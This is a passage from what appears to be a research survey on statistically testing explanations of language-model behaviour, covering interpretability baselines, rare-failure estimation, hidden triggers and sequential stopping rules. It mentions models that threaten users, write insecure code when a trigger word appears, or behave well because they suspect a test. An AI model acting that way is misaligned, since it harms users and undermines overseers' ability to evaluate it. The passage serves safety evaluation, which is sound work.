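The tools seem to have failed because their outputs rarely connected a cause with an effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit changed the behavior. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of them. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the transcript improved AUROC by only 0.001. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar redundancy in earlier benchmarks for tools that describe activations, where the descriptions for some tasks added nothing to what could be inferred from the input text by the describing model.

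The result doesn't cover tools that change a prompt or the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because using one would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to guess. The result also doesn't contradict earlier studies in which similar tools helped uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such quirks often show up as content that isn't in the prompt, whereas the causes in CHIVE's cases are usually visible in the prompt among many other details.

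People most want these tools for questions that no edit can clearly answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that when a tool fails on questions we can check, we have reason to trust it less on ones we can't. That seems fair, although the argument is by analogy.

The inputs are a likelier reason for the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues than the predictor. A patient's profile has a handful of features, so an explanation that names the important ones covers most of the changes a tester could make. CHIVE's transcripts are often long, and an explanation can be partly right without covering the particular edit in a claim. Opus 4.8 is also stronger than any predictor Mayne and colleagues used, and stronger predictors gain less. But when Karvonen and colleagues tested models' own explanations of their odd behavior, those from untrained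 models didn't help even a predictor as weak as Gemma 3 12B.

Training models to give explanations like those from CHIVE's investigations helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. The trained models confidently made specific predictions, many of them wrong, so a strong predictor would have done better without their explanations.

### Probes that separate rival explanations

An explanation can beat the baseline and still be worse than a rival. Suppose one explanation predicts the model correctly on 90% of inputs of every kind, and a second makes the same yes/no prediction on 90% of inputs. Where the two disagree, the second is right only 10% of the time, but its overall accuracy still looks high at 82% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%).

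Only inputs on which two explanations make different predictions can show which is better. With 12 such inputs, a tester can require at least 10 to favor the same explanation. This would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good, and the better explanation will pass 89% of the time. Only one in ten random inputs produces a disagreement, so finding 12 takes about 120 inputs on average. If the explanations disagreed on 1% of inputs, it would take about 1,200.

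Looking for disagreements is cheap because it doesn't require running the model under study. A predictor can apply both explanations to thousands of candidate inputs, and the tester then runs the model only where the predictions differ. (The accuracy on these probes says little about accuracy on ordinary traffic, unless the tester reweights the results.)

Rival explanations are also easy to generate. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for the five most likely causes of each. Researchers had previously found the causes with an interpretability tool. For each behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

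Gemma's error with `randomNum` shows the value of a probe for which rival explanations predict different results. One explanation is that any names suggesting a range mislead Gemma, and a rival is that only the words "max" and "min" do. Both predict many errors with the original names and few with `a` and `b`, so neither prompt can separate them. Their predictions differ for `upper` and `lower`, where Gemma made the error in 17 of 30 responses. That is far more than the rival predicts, but well below the 26 of 30 with the original names. With `range` and `offset`, the rate was 20%. The most likely explanation is a third one, that the error becomes more common the more strongly the names suggest an upper and lower limit.

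### Controls with nothing to explain

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should try their methods on systems that have nothing to explain, because many methods produce an explanation even for those systems.

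Its main control is a network with the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. The researcher applies the method to the real network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper tested this on BERT, an older language model, by training small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from its activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers beat those trained on the randomized copies. Much of the information was already in the input words and was still there after they passed through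 random layers. Guessing was therefore the wrong baseline, as it is when a predictor can read the answer from the transcript.

One way to get a control for a behavioral explanation is to shuffle the labels that mark which responses show the behavior, then have the same person or agent explain the shuffled data. A model with random weights won't work as the control because it produces gibberish. Any explanation of the shuffled data is spurious, so if such explanations do about as well on the tester's checks as explanations of the real data, passing those checks is very little evidence that an explanation is correct.

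### Which failures more data can cure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The table applies them to behavioral explanations.

| Failure | Example | Would more probes cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A gain of 8 points on 100 probes is due to chance | Yes |
| Misspecification | A one-sentence rule can't capture a behavior with ten causes | No, it takes a richer explanation |
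| Non-identifiability | Two explanations make the same prediction on every available test | No, it takes a new kind of test |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | High accuracy is credited to an explanation, but the baseline does as well | No, the tester has to measure the gain |

More probes can reveal misspecification by measuring precisely how far the best explanation falls short, but they can't fix it. Non-identifiability is harder to notice because every result looks good.

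Suppose that in a log of conversations, every doctor uses technical vocabulary and nobody else does. The explanations "The model flatters doctors" and "The model flatters people who use technical vocabulary" then predict the same thing for every message. Even a million messages from the log couldn't show which is right, but a few edited ones could, such as a doctor's message rewritten in plain language or a bus driver's rewritten with technical terms.

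The paper works through a similar case in a tiny network. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the explanation that uses only B, because the network now outputs 1 and that explanation predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. Only the explanation that uses both nodes passes both tests. The paper concedes that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

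### Objections to the statistical view

Some researchers would answer that the failures come from particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a classifier's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers rediscovered one at a time. The argument is persuasive for random baselines, but a better tool could still reveal evidence that no statistical correction would.

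Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm and that the goal is to find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that non-identifiability is a bigger problem for them than for anyone else, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness and may not care whether it is the only one that fits. The paper accepts usefulness as the goal but notes that an explanation that explains nothing can still score well on a benchmark without a control. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

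The pragmatists are right that non-identifiability does a service's operator no harm if two explanations make the same prediction for every message the service will ever receive. But testers rarely know what those messages will be. If a doctor writes in plain language, for example, only one of the two explanations will predict the response.

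## Rare inputs that a small test set misses

An explanation that predicts a model correctly in 300 probes out of 300 may still be wrong almost 1% of the time. The calculation that required 29 clean probes to show 90% accuracy also gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate p after any number n of clean, independent probes. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table gives the expected number of failures in a million uses if the true rate equals the upper bound.

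| Probes, all correct | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,034 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 9,936 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 probes with no failures, and showing they are rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 takes 2,995,731. If the tester allows one failure, the 1-in-1,000 case takes about 4,740 probes.

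The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But an explanation with real exceptions will often pass every probe too. One that is wrong on 1 input in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300 probes, and it will be wrong about 1,000 times in a million uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that scale, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day.

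Whether this matters depends on the explanation. A few thousand exceptions would hardly damage the claim that range-like parameter names mislead Gemma. They would ruin "The model threatens people only in fiction they asked for", which a company might rely on when deciding whether to release the model. (Grading also gets harder at these rates, since a grader with a 3% false-positive rate would flag about 90 of 3,000 harmless responses.)

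### Rare inputs and rare responses

A failure can be rare because the input that causes it is rare, or because a common input only occasionally gets a bad response. Suppose a model threatens the user in 1 response in 10,000. One prompt in 10,000 might trigger a threat every time, or every prompt might trigger one once in 10,000 tries. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but sampling 30,000 responses to a single ordinary prompt would help. There is a 95% chance of seeing at least one threat if every prompt carries the risk, but almost certainly there will be none if only one prompt in 10,000 does.

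Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that safety tests concentrate on rare inputs and neglect rare responses. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

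Grader errors may account for some of that increase. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful in 10,000 samples, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes, but the share of requests with at least one flagged answer is unusually sensitive to those mistakes.

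The probability of a rare response also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under study. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A thorough test of one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model responds when the same request is worded differently.

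### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures among many thousands of queries by testing only 100 to 1,000. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behavior. This is more informative than a single yes or no, because a query that has never produced the behavior may still have a 0.1% or a 0.00001% chance of doing so.

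They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and look only at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

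once ψ is high enough. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% (10⁻³) and the tenth highest is 0.01% (10⁻⁴). A tester who sampled one response to each query would almost certainly have seen no failures. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The worst query should have a probability of about 0.56% (10 to the power −2.25) among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million.

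This forecast depends on very few data points. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million queries would have been 1.4%. Fitting a line to ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution. This amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

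| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast is clearly better, and it underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average, or more. (Many of these were errors about tiny probabilities. The average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.)

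In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, which misses every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 full responses to each of 10,000 queries, and the average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Sampling like this takes a lot of compute, and 100 responses are too few to reliably measure a probability much below 1%.

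*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and instead trains AI agents so that the method works on them. During training, the paper randomly splits the tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling can measure a small elicitation probability with far fewer responses. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior more often, and gives each response a weight to correct for this:

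estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal give to response xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the original model makes a threat in 0.01% of its responses to some prompt, and the proposal does so in 50%. If every threat is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal, each one gets a weight of 0.0002. If a tester samples 100 responses from the proposal and finds 52 threats, the estimated rate for the original model is 52 × 0.0002/100, or 0.0104%, with a standard error of about 0.001%. The tester would need about a million responses from the original model to get the same precision.

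The method underestimates the failure rate when the proposal never produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model also makes veiled threats in 0.03% of its responses, bringing the true total to 0.04%, and the proposal never makes them. The estimate will still be about 0.01%, with the same small standard error, so the error can't be detected from the data.

A proposal that produces veiled threats very rarely, say in 0.001% of responses, is hardly better. Each veiled threat then gets a weight of 30. A tester who samples 100 responses will see no veiled threats 99.9% of the time and report a rate of about 0.01%. The rest of the time, a single veiled threat will push the estimate to about 30%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, but almost every individual estimate is about a quarter of the true value.

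Angell and colleagues build their proposal from the original model by finding a direction in its internal activations associated with refusing requests and partly removing it while the model writes. They can also blend in the original model's predictions at each token, so every response the original could give remains possible. This meets the formal condition for the method to work, but a possible response may still not appear in a sample of 500.

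On the 313 harmful requests, they report that importance sampling matched direct estimates from 10,000 responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest cases. One of their estimates is a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues measured how broadening the definition of a failure affects estimates of its rate. They tuned two proposal-based methods, one from Angell and colleagues, to find toxic stories from a small story-writing model. Then they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate of toxic stories rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, but both methods underestimated the new rate by about 60% because they had rarely sampled the milder stories that now counted as toxic.

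### Reaching a rare response in stages

Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. It starts many responses at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to fail. At each pause, it copies responses in small groups and drops responses from large ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses seem likely to fail, and each has a weight of 0.001. The method might replace them with 500 copies weighted 0.00002 each, which keeps their total weight at 0.01. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished responses that count as failures. Poor guesses about which responses are likely to fail make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

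Liu and colleagues examined one story prompt closely and found modest gains. The best version was about as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many responses. The same calculation, using the spreads they report, gives 0.5 and 0.6 for the two proposal-based methods, so both did worse than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues found much larger, tenfold savings, though with a different model and behavior. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to a direct estimate from about a million stories. Only 13 of those stories were toxic, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, and the average estimates from all the competitive methods fall within that range.

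*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from physics and uses it to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The technique cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. The tester then reweights the stories to correct for this bias.

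They compared it with 4.2 million directly sampled stories, generating about the same number of tokens with each method. Direct sampling found few or no stories at the extremes, while the biased samples covered the whole range. Doubling the number of edits changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The method also found a failure that few people would have thought to look for. The model gave a high probability to stories that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which were among the hardest to read.

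Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use stages to study rare prompts instead of rare responses. Their method needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models. They looked for prompts that cause extremely long responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all at least 492 tokens. They made small changes to those prompts to produce a new set that also passed 492 tokens, kept the top 10% again (1,022 tokens), and repeated this once more (2,243 tokens). In the last set, 23.3% of the responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

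0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have contained no such response 42% of the time, and usually only one or two otherwise.

This figure applies only to artificial prompts, each made of 40 tokens picked from a small helper model's vocabulary using random numbers. Changing the helper model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of an extremely repetitive response was 5.0% with one helper and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their numbers are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behavior.

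Stages also require a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure, such as length, toxicity or reading difficulty. Many claims about explanations have no such score, because a prediction is either right or wrong. A tester would need a substitute, such as the probability the model gives to the output the explanation rules out.

### Estimates from a model's activations

Some failures are too rare for even these methods to find. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a model's activations to estimate how often a particular token will be its top prediction when the input is random tokens. The probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu got the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, although a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times among them.

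Searching directly for inputs that produce the target token, then reweighting them, often found none and gave an estimate of zero. An older method avoids this by splitting the activations from each input into two parts, one that favors the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 real inputs yield 100 million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which isn't quite true, and the method overestimated the rarest events.

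Parulekar and Liu instead fit a distribution to the activations and move through it in stages, using the target token's margin over other tokens as the score. Their estimates were less biased than the older method's but varied more. Which method is better depends on how errors are penalized, and the older one did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. Both methods can produce activations that no real input would cause. The models they tested had only one to four layers, and every event was a single token, so it is still unclear whether this approach can estimate how often a large model's behavior contradicts an explanation.

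### Triggers that the test inputs don't contain

The methods assume different things about inputs that the tester never ran.

| Method | What the tester runs | Assumption about other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Random inputs | They come from the same population |
| Extreme-value forecast | Many responses to each of 100 to 1,000 random queries | They come from the same population, and the worst of them continue the trend of the ten worst tested |
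| Importance sampling, and the staged methods of Liu and Dorman and their colleagues | Many responses to one prompt | None, because the estimate covers only that prompt |
| The staged method of Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | They resemble the artificial prompts, and small changes to mild failures lead to severe ones |
| Activation estimates | Activations from random inputs | Their activations follow the fitted pattern |

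Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a message mentions a certain company, and 1 message in 100,000 does. A random test of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing no such message. Every elicitation probability in the test then comes from an ordinary message, including the ten highest, which are used to fit the line. If ordinary messages almost never lead to insecure code, the forecast for a million messages will be close to zero, but about ten of them will mention the company and get insecure code.

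Extrapolation can't predict this because nothing in the ordinary messages leads up to it. The company's name switches the behavior on, and a message that almost mentions the company is no more likely to trigger it than any other. Counting does give a correct upper bound, 0.3% after 1,000 clean messages, but that bound isn't very informative. A test of 300,000 messages would probably include the trigger.

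If the company didn't exist when the tester collected the messages, no number of them would reveal the problem. The 3/n bound would still be correct for the old messages but wouldn't apply to new ones. Jones and colleagues raise a similar concern about users who adapt their queries to the model, and they tested their forecasts only on new queries from the same source.

### Searching for exceptions

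A tester who suspects a trigger can look for it directly by optimizing prompts, asking another model to write difficult ones, or guessing. One exception disproves a claim that something never happens, so a good search tests such a claim better than thousands of random probes.

The search doesn't show how common the exception is. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find a failure too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss common failures by trying the wrong inputs. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify the 3/n bound either, because that bound requires random inputs, and even ten thousand failed attempts to find an exception might all be variations on one bad idea.

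*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares how well typical conversations from real use and deliberately challenging ones predict how often a new model will misbehave. The typical conversations gave the better prediction for six of nine categories of disallowed content, including all four where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release but only two of the other five. Eshra and colleagues note that this kind of simulation, like any direct sampling, becomes imprecise when the behavior is rare enough.

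Some methods for estimating rare failures can also make the search for them more efficient. Angell and colleagues suggest sampling several responses to each candidate prompt, since a prompt that looks safe after one response may fail on the twentieth. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing prompts. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by a factor of more than 100. Always picking the model that won more often would have been correct 54% of the time.

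Once a search has found an exception, the tester can often estimate its frequency separately. In the example of the company's name, the tester can count how many messages in a recent log mention it, without running the model. If the share is 10 in a million, and the model writes insecure code in 27 of 30 responses to such messages, the trigger causes about 9 failures per million messages. The total failure rate may be higher, because the search may have found only one of several triggers.

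## Deciding when to stop probing

If an explanation gets its first four probes wrong, there is little reason to run another 46, but a tester using a fixed sample size would run them anyway. In practice, most testers look at results as they come in. Looking is harmless by itself, but stopping as soon as the results look good leads to false positives.

Suppose an edit has no effect, and a tester compares the two batches after every 20 responses, stopping the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of getting at least one rises with every comparison, although the risks don't simply add up because the comparisons share data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast the total risk rises for equally spaced comparisons, and how strict each comparison must be to keep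 it at 5%.

| Looks at the data | False positives with a 5% test at each look | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the total is 53%, and a tester who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result from an edit that does nothing. The stricter levels in the last column solve this problem if the tester sets the number of looks in advance. Pocock applies them to a lymphoma trial with five looks. At the fifth, 34% of patients had responded to one treatment and 53% to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would pass an ordinary test, but it is above the required 0.0158, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

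### Agents that edit until something works

An agent that keeps editing a prompt until one edit seems to change the behavior also risks a false positive. The risk grows faster than with repeated looks, because each edit brings a new batch of responses. In Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, an agent tries 5 to 15 edits per investigation. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and none of 15 edits affects it. With 30 responses per batch and one shared baseline, at least one edit will seem to change the rate by at least 30 percentage points in 22% of investigations. With 10 responses per batch, as in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, this will happen in 94% of investigations, and an apparent change of at least 50 points will occur in 31%.

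The share of wrong explanations is probably lower than this, since the agent has to make sense of all its edits together and a separate model call scores the investigation. Neither safeguard collects new data, but rerunning the successful edit and the original prompt does. An edit with no real effect will repeat a 30-point change in the same direction only 1.4% of the time with fresh batches of 30, compared with 13% for fresh batches of 10, so the larger batches are worth using at this stage.

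### A test built for early stopping

Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for people who want to check the results after every observation. The tester picks two accuracies, one too low to accept and one good enough, and tracks a ratio of how likely the results are under the second to how likely they are under the first. The ratio starts at 1. If the accuracies are 80% and 95%, each correct prediction multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875, and each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The tester accepts the explanation if the ratio reaches 20 and abandons it if the ratio falls to 0.05.

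After 17 correct predictions in a row, the ratio is 18.6. The eighteenth raises it to 22, which is enough to accept the explanation. Making up for one error requires about eight more correct predictions, so an explanation with one error passes after 26 correct ones. Three errors in the first nine probes are enough to abandon an explanation.

The smallest fixed-size test that keeps both kinds of mistake below 5% has 50 probes and allows five errors. The table compares it with the sequential test, assuming independent probes.

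| | Fixed size | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Average probes if accuracy is 95% | 50 | 31 |
| Average probes if accuracy is 80% | 50 | 23 |
| Explanations with 95% accuracy that fail | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Explanations with 80% accuracy that pass | 4.8% | 4.5% |

A common approximation, found in *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019), divides the average logarithm of the ratio when probing stops by the logarithm's average change per probe. It gives 28 and 19 probes here. These figures are too low because the approximation assumes the ratio stops exactly at a limit, but a single error can move it well past 0.05.

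Savings of this size are typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied an idealized version in which evidence arrives continuously. With both error rates at 5%, the sequential test needs 51% fewer observations on average, and with both at 1% it needs 58% fewer. Whenever the two error rates are equal, the saving is between 36% and 75%. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that, if either of the two accuracies is the true one, no test whose error rates are both at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

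About 12% of explanations with 95% accuracy need more than 50 probes to reach a decision. The test takes longest when the accuracy is between the two the tester named. At 89%, the ratio drifts neither up nor down. A decision then takes about 46 probes on average, and the explanation passes slightly more than half the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the accuracy is above 80%, but much weaker evidence that it is near 95%.

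### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The same running ratio works for a tester who has no stopping plan. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the claim the tester is trying to rule out, here that the accuracy is no higher than 80%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, explains the e-value as a bet. A skeptic pays one dollar for a ticket that pays out E dollars, where E is the e-value calculated from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most one dollar, so the skeptic can't expect to profit.

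Each probe in the example is a bet of this kind. A dollar becomes $1.1875 if the prediction is correct and $0.25 if it is wrong. The average return is exactly one dollar at 80% accuracy (0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25), less at lower accuracy, and $1.14 at 95%. The skeptic stakes all their money on every probe, so their wealth is the running product of the payouts.

The tester may check this product at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and no rule for quitting can make them profitable on average. If the wealth reached $20 in more than 5% of runs, a skeptic starting with $1 and quitting at $20 would profit on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the tester looks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

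A p-value depends on the plan for when to stop as well as on the data. The textbook gives the example of a coin that lands heads seven times in eight tosses, with the one tail on the third toss. If the plan was to toss it eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. Someone who has only the results can't tell which p-value is right, but the e-value is the same under both plans.

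E-values also let another tester continue an unfinished test. Fifteen correct predictions in a row give a product of 13.2, which isn't enough. A colleague can run more probes months later and multiply the old product by the new one, even if the first result was the reason for continuing. Under the textbook's conditions, testers must include every batch, even disappointing ones, and fix each bet before its data arrive. They also can't switch to e-values after an ordinary test misses the 5% level, because that test has already used up the permitted risk.

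The bets are fair only if each probe has at most an 80% chance of success given all the earlier ones. Eighteen responses to one prompt don't meet this condition, so each probe should use a new input drawn at random from the target distribution.

### Turning a p-value into an e-value

Claims about an edit usually come with a p-value for each pair of batches. A function that converts p-values into e-values is called a calibrator, and *E-values* (2019) sets out the theory. A common choice is

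E = κp^(κ−1),

where the tester picks κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.0004 gives 0.5/0.02, or 25. The formula is valid because a p-value from an exact test of a true null hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of κp^(κ−1) over that range is exactly 1. The simpler formula 1/p has an infinite average, so it isn't an e-value.

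A p-value of 0.05 converts to an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 to give an e-value of 20. The conversion is more useful over several rounds, because the e-values multiply. Three pairs of batches with p-values of 0.03 give e-values of 2.9 each, for a product of 24. A pair that shows no effect, with a p-value of 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.71. Each round needs new samples from both the original and the edited prompt, since a shared baseline would make the p-values depend on each other.

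### What it costs to look at any time

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that protecting a test against every possible stopping rule makes it less powerful. In the example with 50 probes, the fixed-size test allows five errors, and an explanation with 95% accuracy passes it 96% of the time. If the tester instead requires the running product to be at least 20 after the same 50 probes, five errors are too many, because they leave the product at only 2.2. The explanation can then make at most three errors, and it passes 76% of the time.

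A tester who accepts the disadvantages of a test that allows early checks should therefore make those checks. A tester who checks after every probe and stops once the evidence score reaches 20 passes 85% of such explanations within 50 probes, and 40% within 18. If all the responses will arrive at once, the fixed-size test is better.

Early stopping also distorts the measured accuracy. Every explanation that passes after 18 probes has a perfect score, including those with a true accuracy of 95% or 80%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes an alternative called a confidence sequence, a range that is valid at every sample size at once. It is simpler to run a separate batch of fixed size after the explanation passes and estimate accuracy from that batch alone.

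### Anchors and its successors

Researchers used adaptive sampling to test explanations before language models could write them. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explained individual predictions with if-then rules. For a model that rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule was that any sentence containing "not" and "bad" gets a positive rating. To test a rule, they altered the sentence by keeping the words in the rule and replacing others with similar words of the same part of speech. A rule's precision is the share of these altered sentences for which the model's prediction stays the same, and they required at least 95%.

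Their algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To choose between candidates, it samples altered inputs in pairs, one for the rule with the highest estimated precision so far and one for the rival with the highest upper bound on its precision. It stops comparing them when the leader's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, within a small tolerance, so poor candidates use few samples. It then keeps sampling from the winner until the lower bound is above 95% or the upper bound is below 95%. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a precursor, also used bounds to decide when it had enough samples.

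This procedure can abandon a rule as well as accept one, but it can need many samples when the rule's precision is close to the threshold. Distinguishing 96% precision from 95% takes about 2,700 samples even in a fixed-size test with 80% power.

Later work mostly concerned the altered inputs and the efficiency of the search. *GANchors* (2019) objected that the altered images didn't resemble the ones the model was trained on, and generated more realistic ones. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that the default software for text looks for the shortest precise rule, although the stated aim was to find the rule that covers the most inputs. *XAudit* (2022) showed that for simple linear models, an auditor who receives truthful but unhelpful anchors may need about as many queries as one who receives none. *MAnchors* (2025) saves time by reusing rules from earlier inputs. The objection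 about altered inputs matters most for behavioral explanations. A rule can be 95% precise on sentences with randomly replaced words but much less precise on what users write, and testing it on more of the altered sentences won't reveal the difference.

### A stopping rule that includes giving up

For a single explanation, a tester can write down the two accuracies and a maximum number of probes before starting, then count errors. The following table applies the limits of 20 and 0.05 to accuracies of 80% and 95%.

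| Errors so far | Pass at this many correct | Abandon if no more than this many correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 26 | – |
| 2 | 34 | – |
| 3 | 42 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 14 |
| 5 | 58 | 22 |
| 6 | 66 | 30 |

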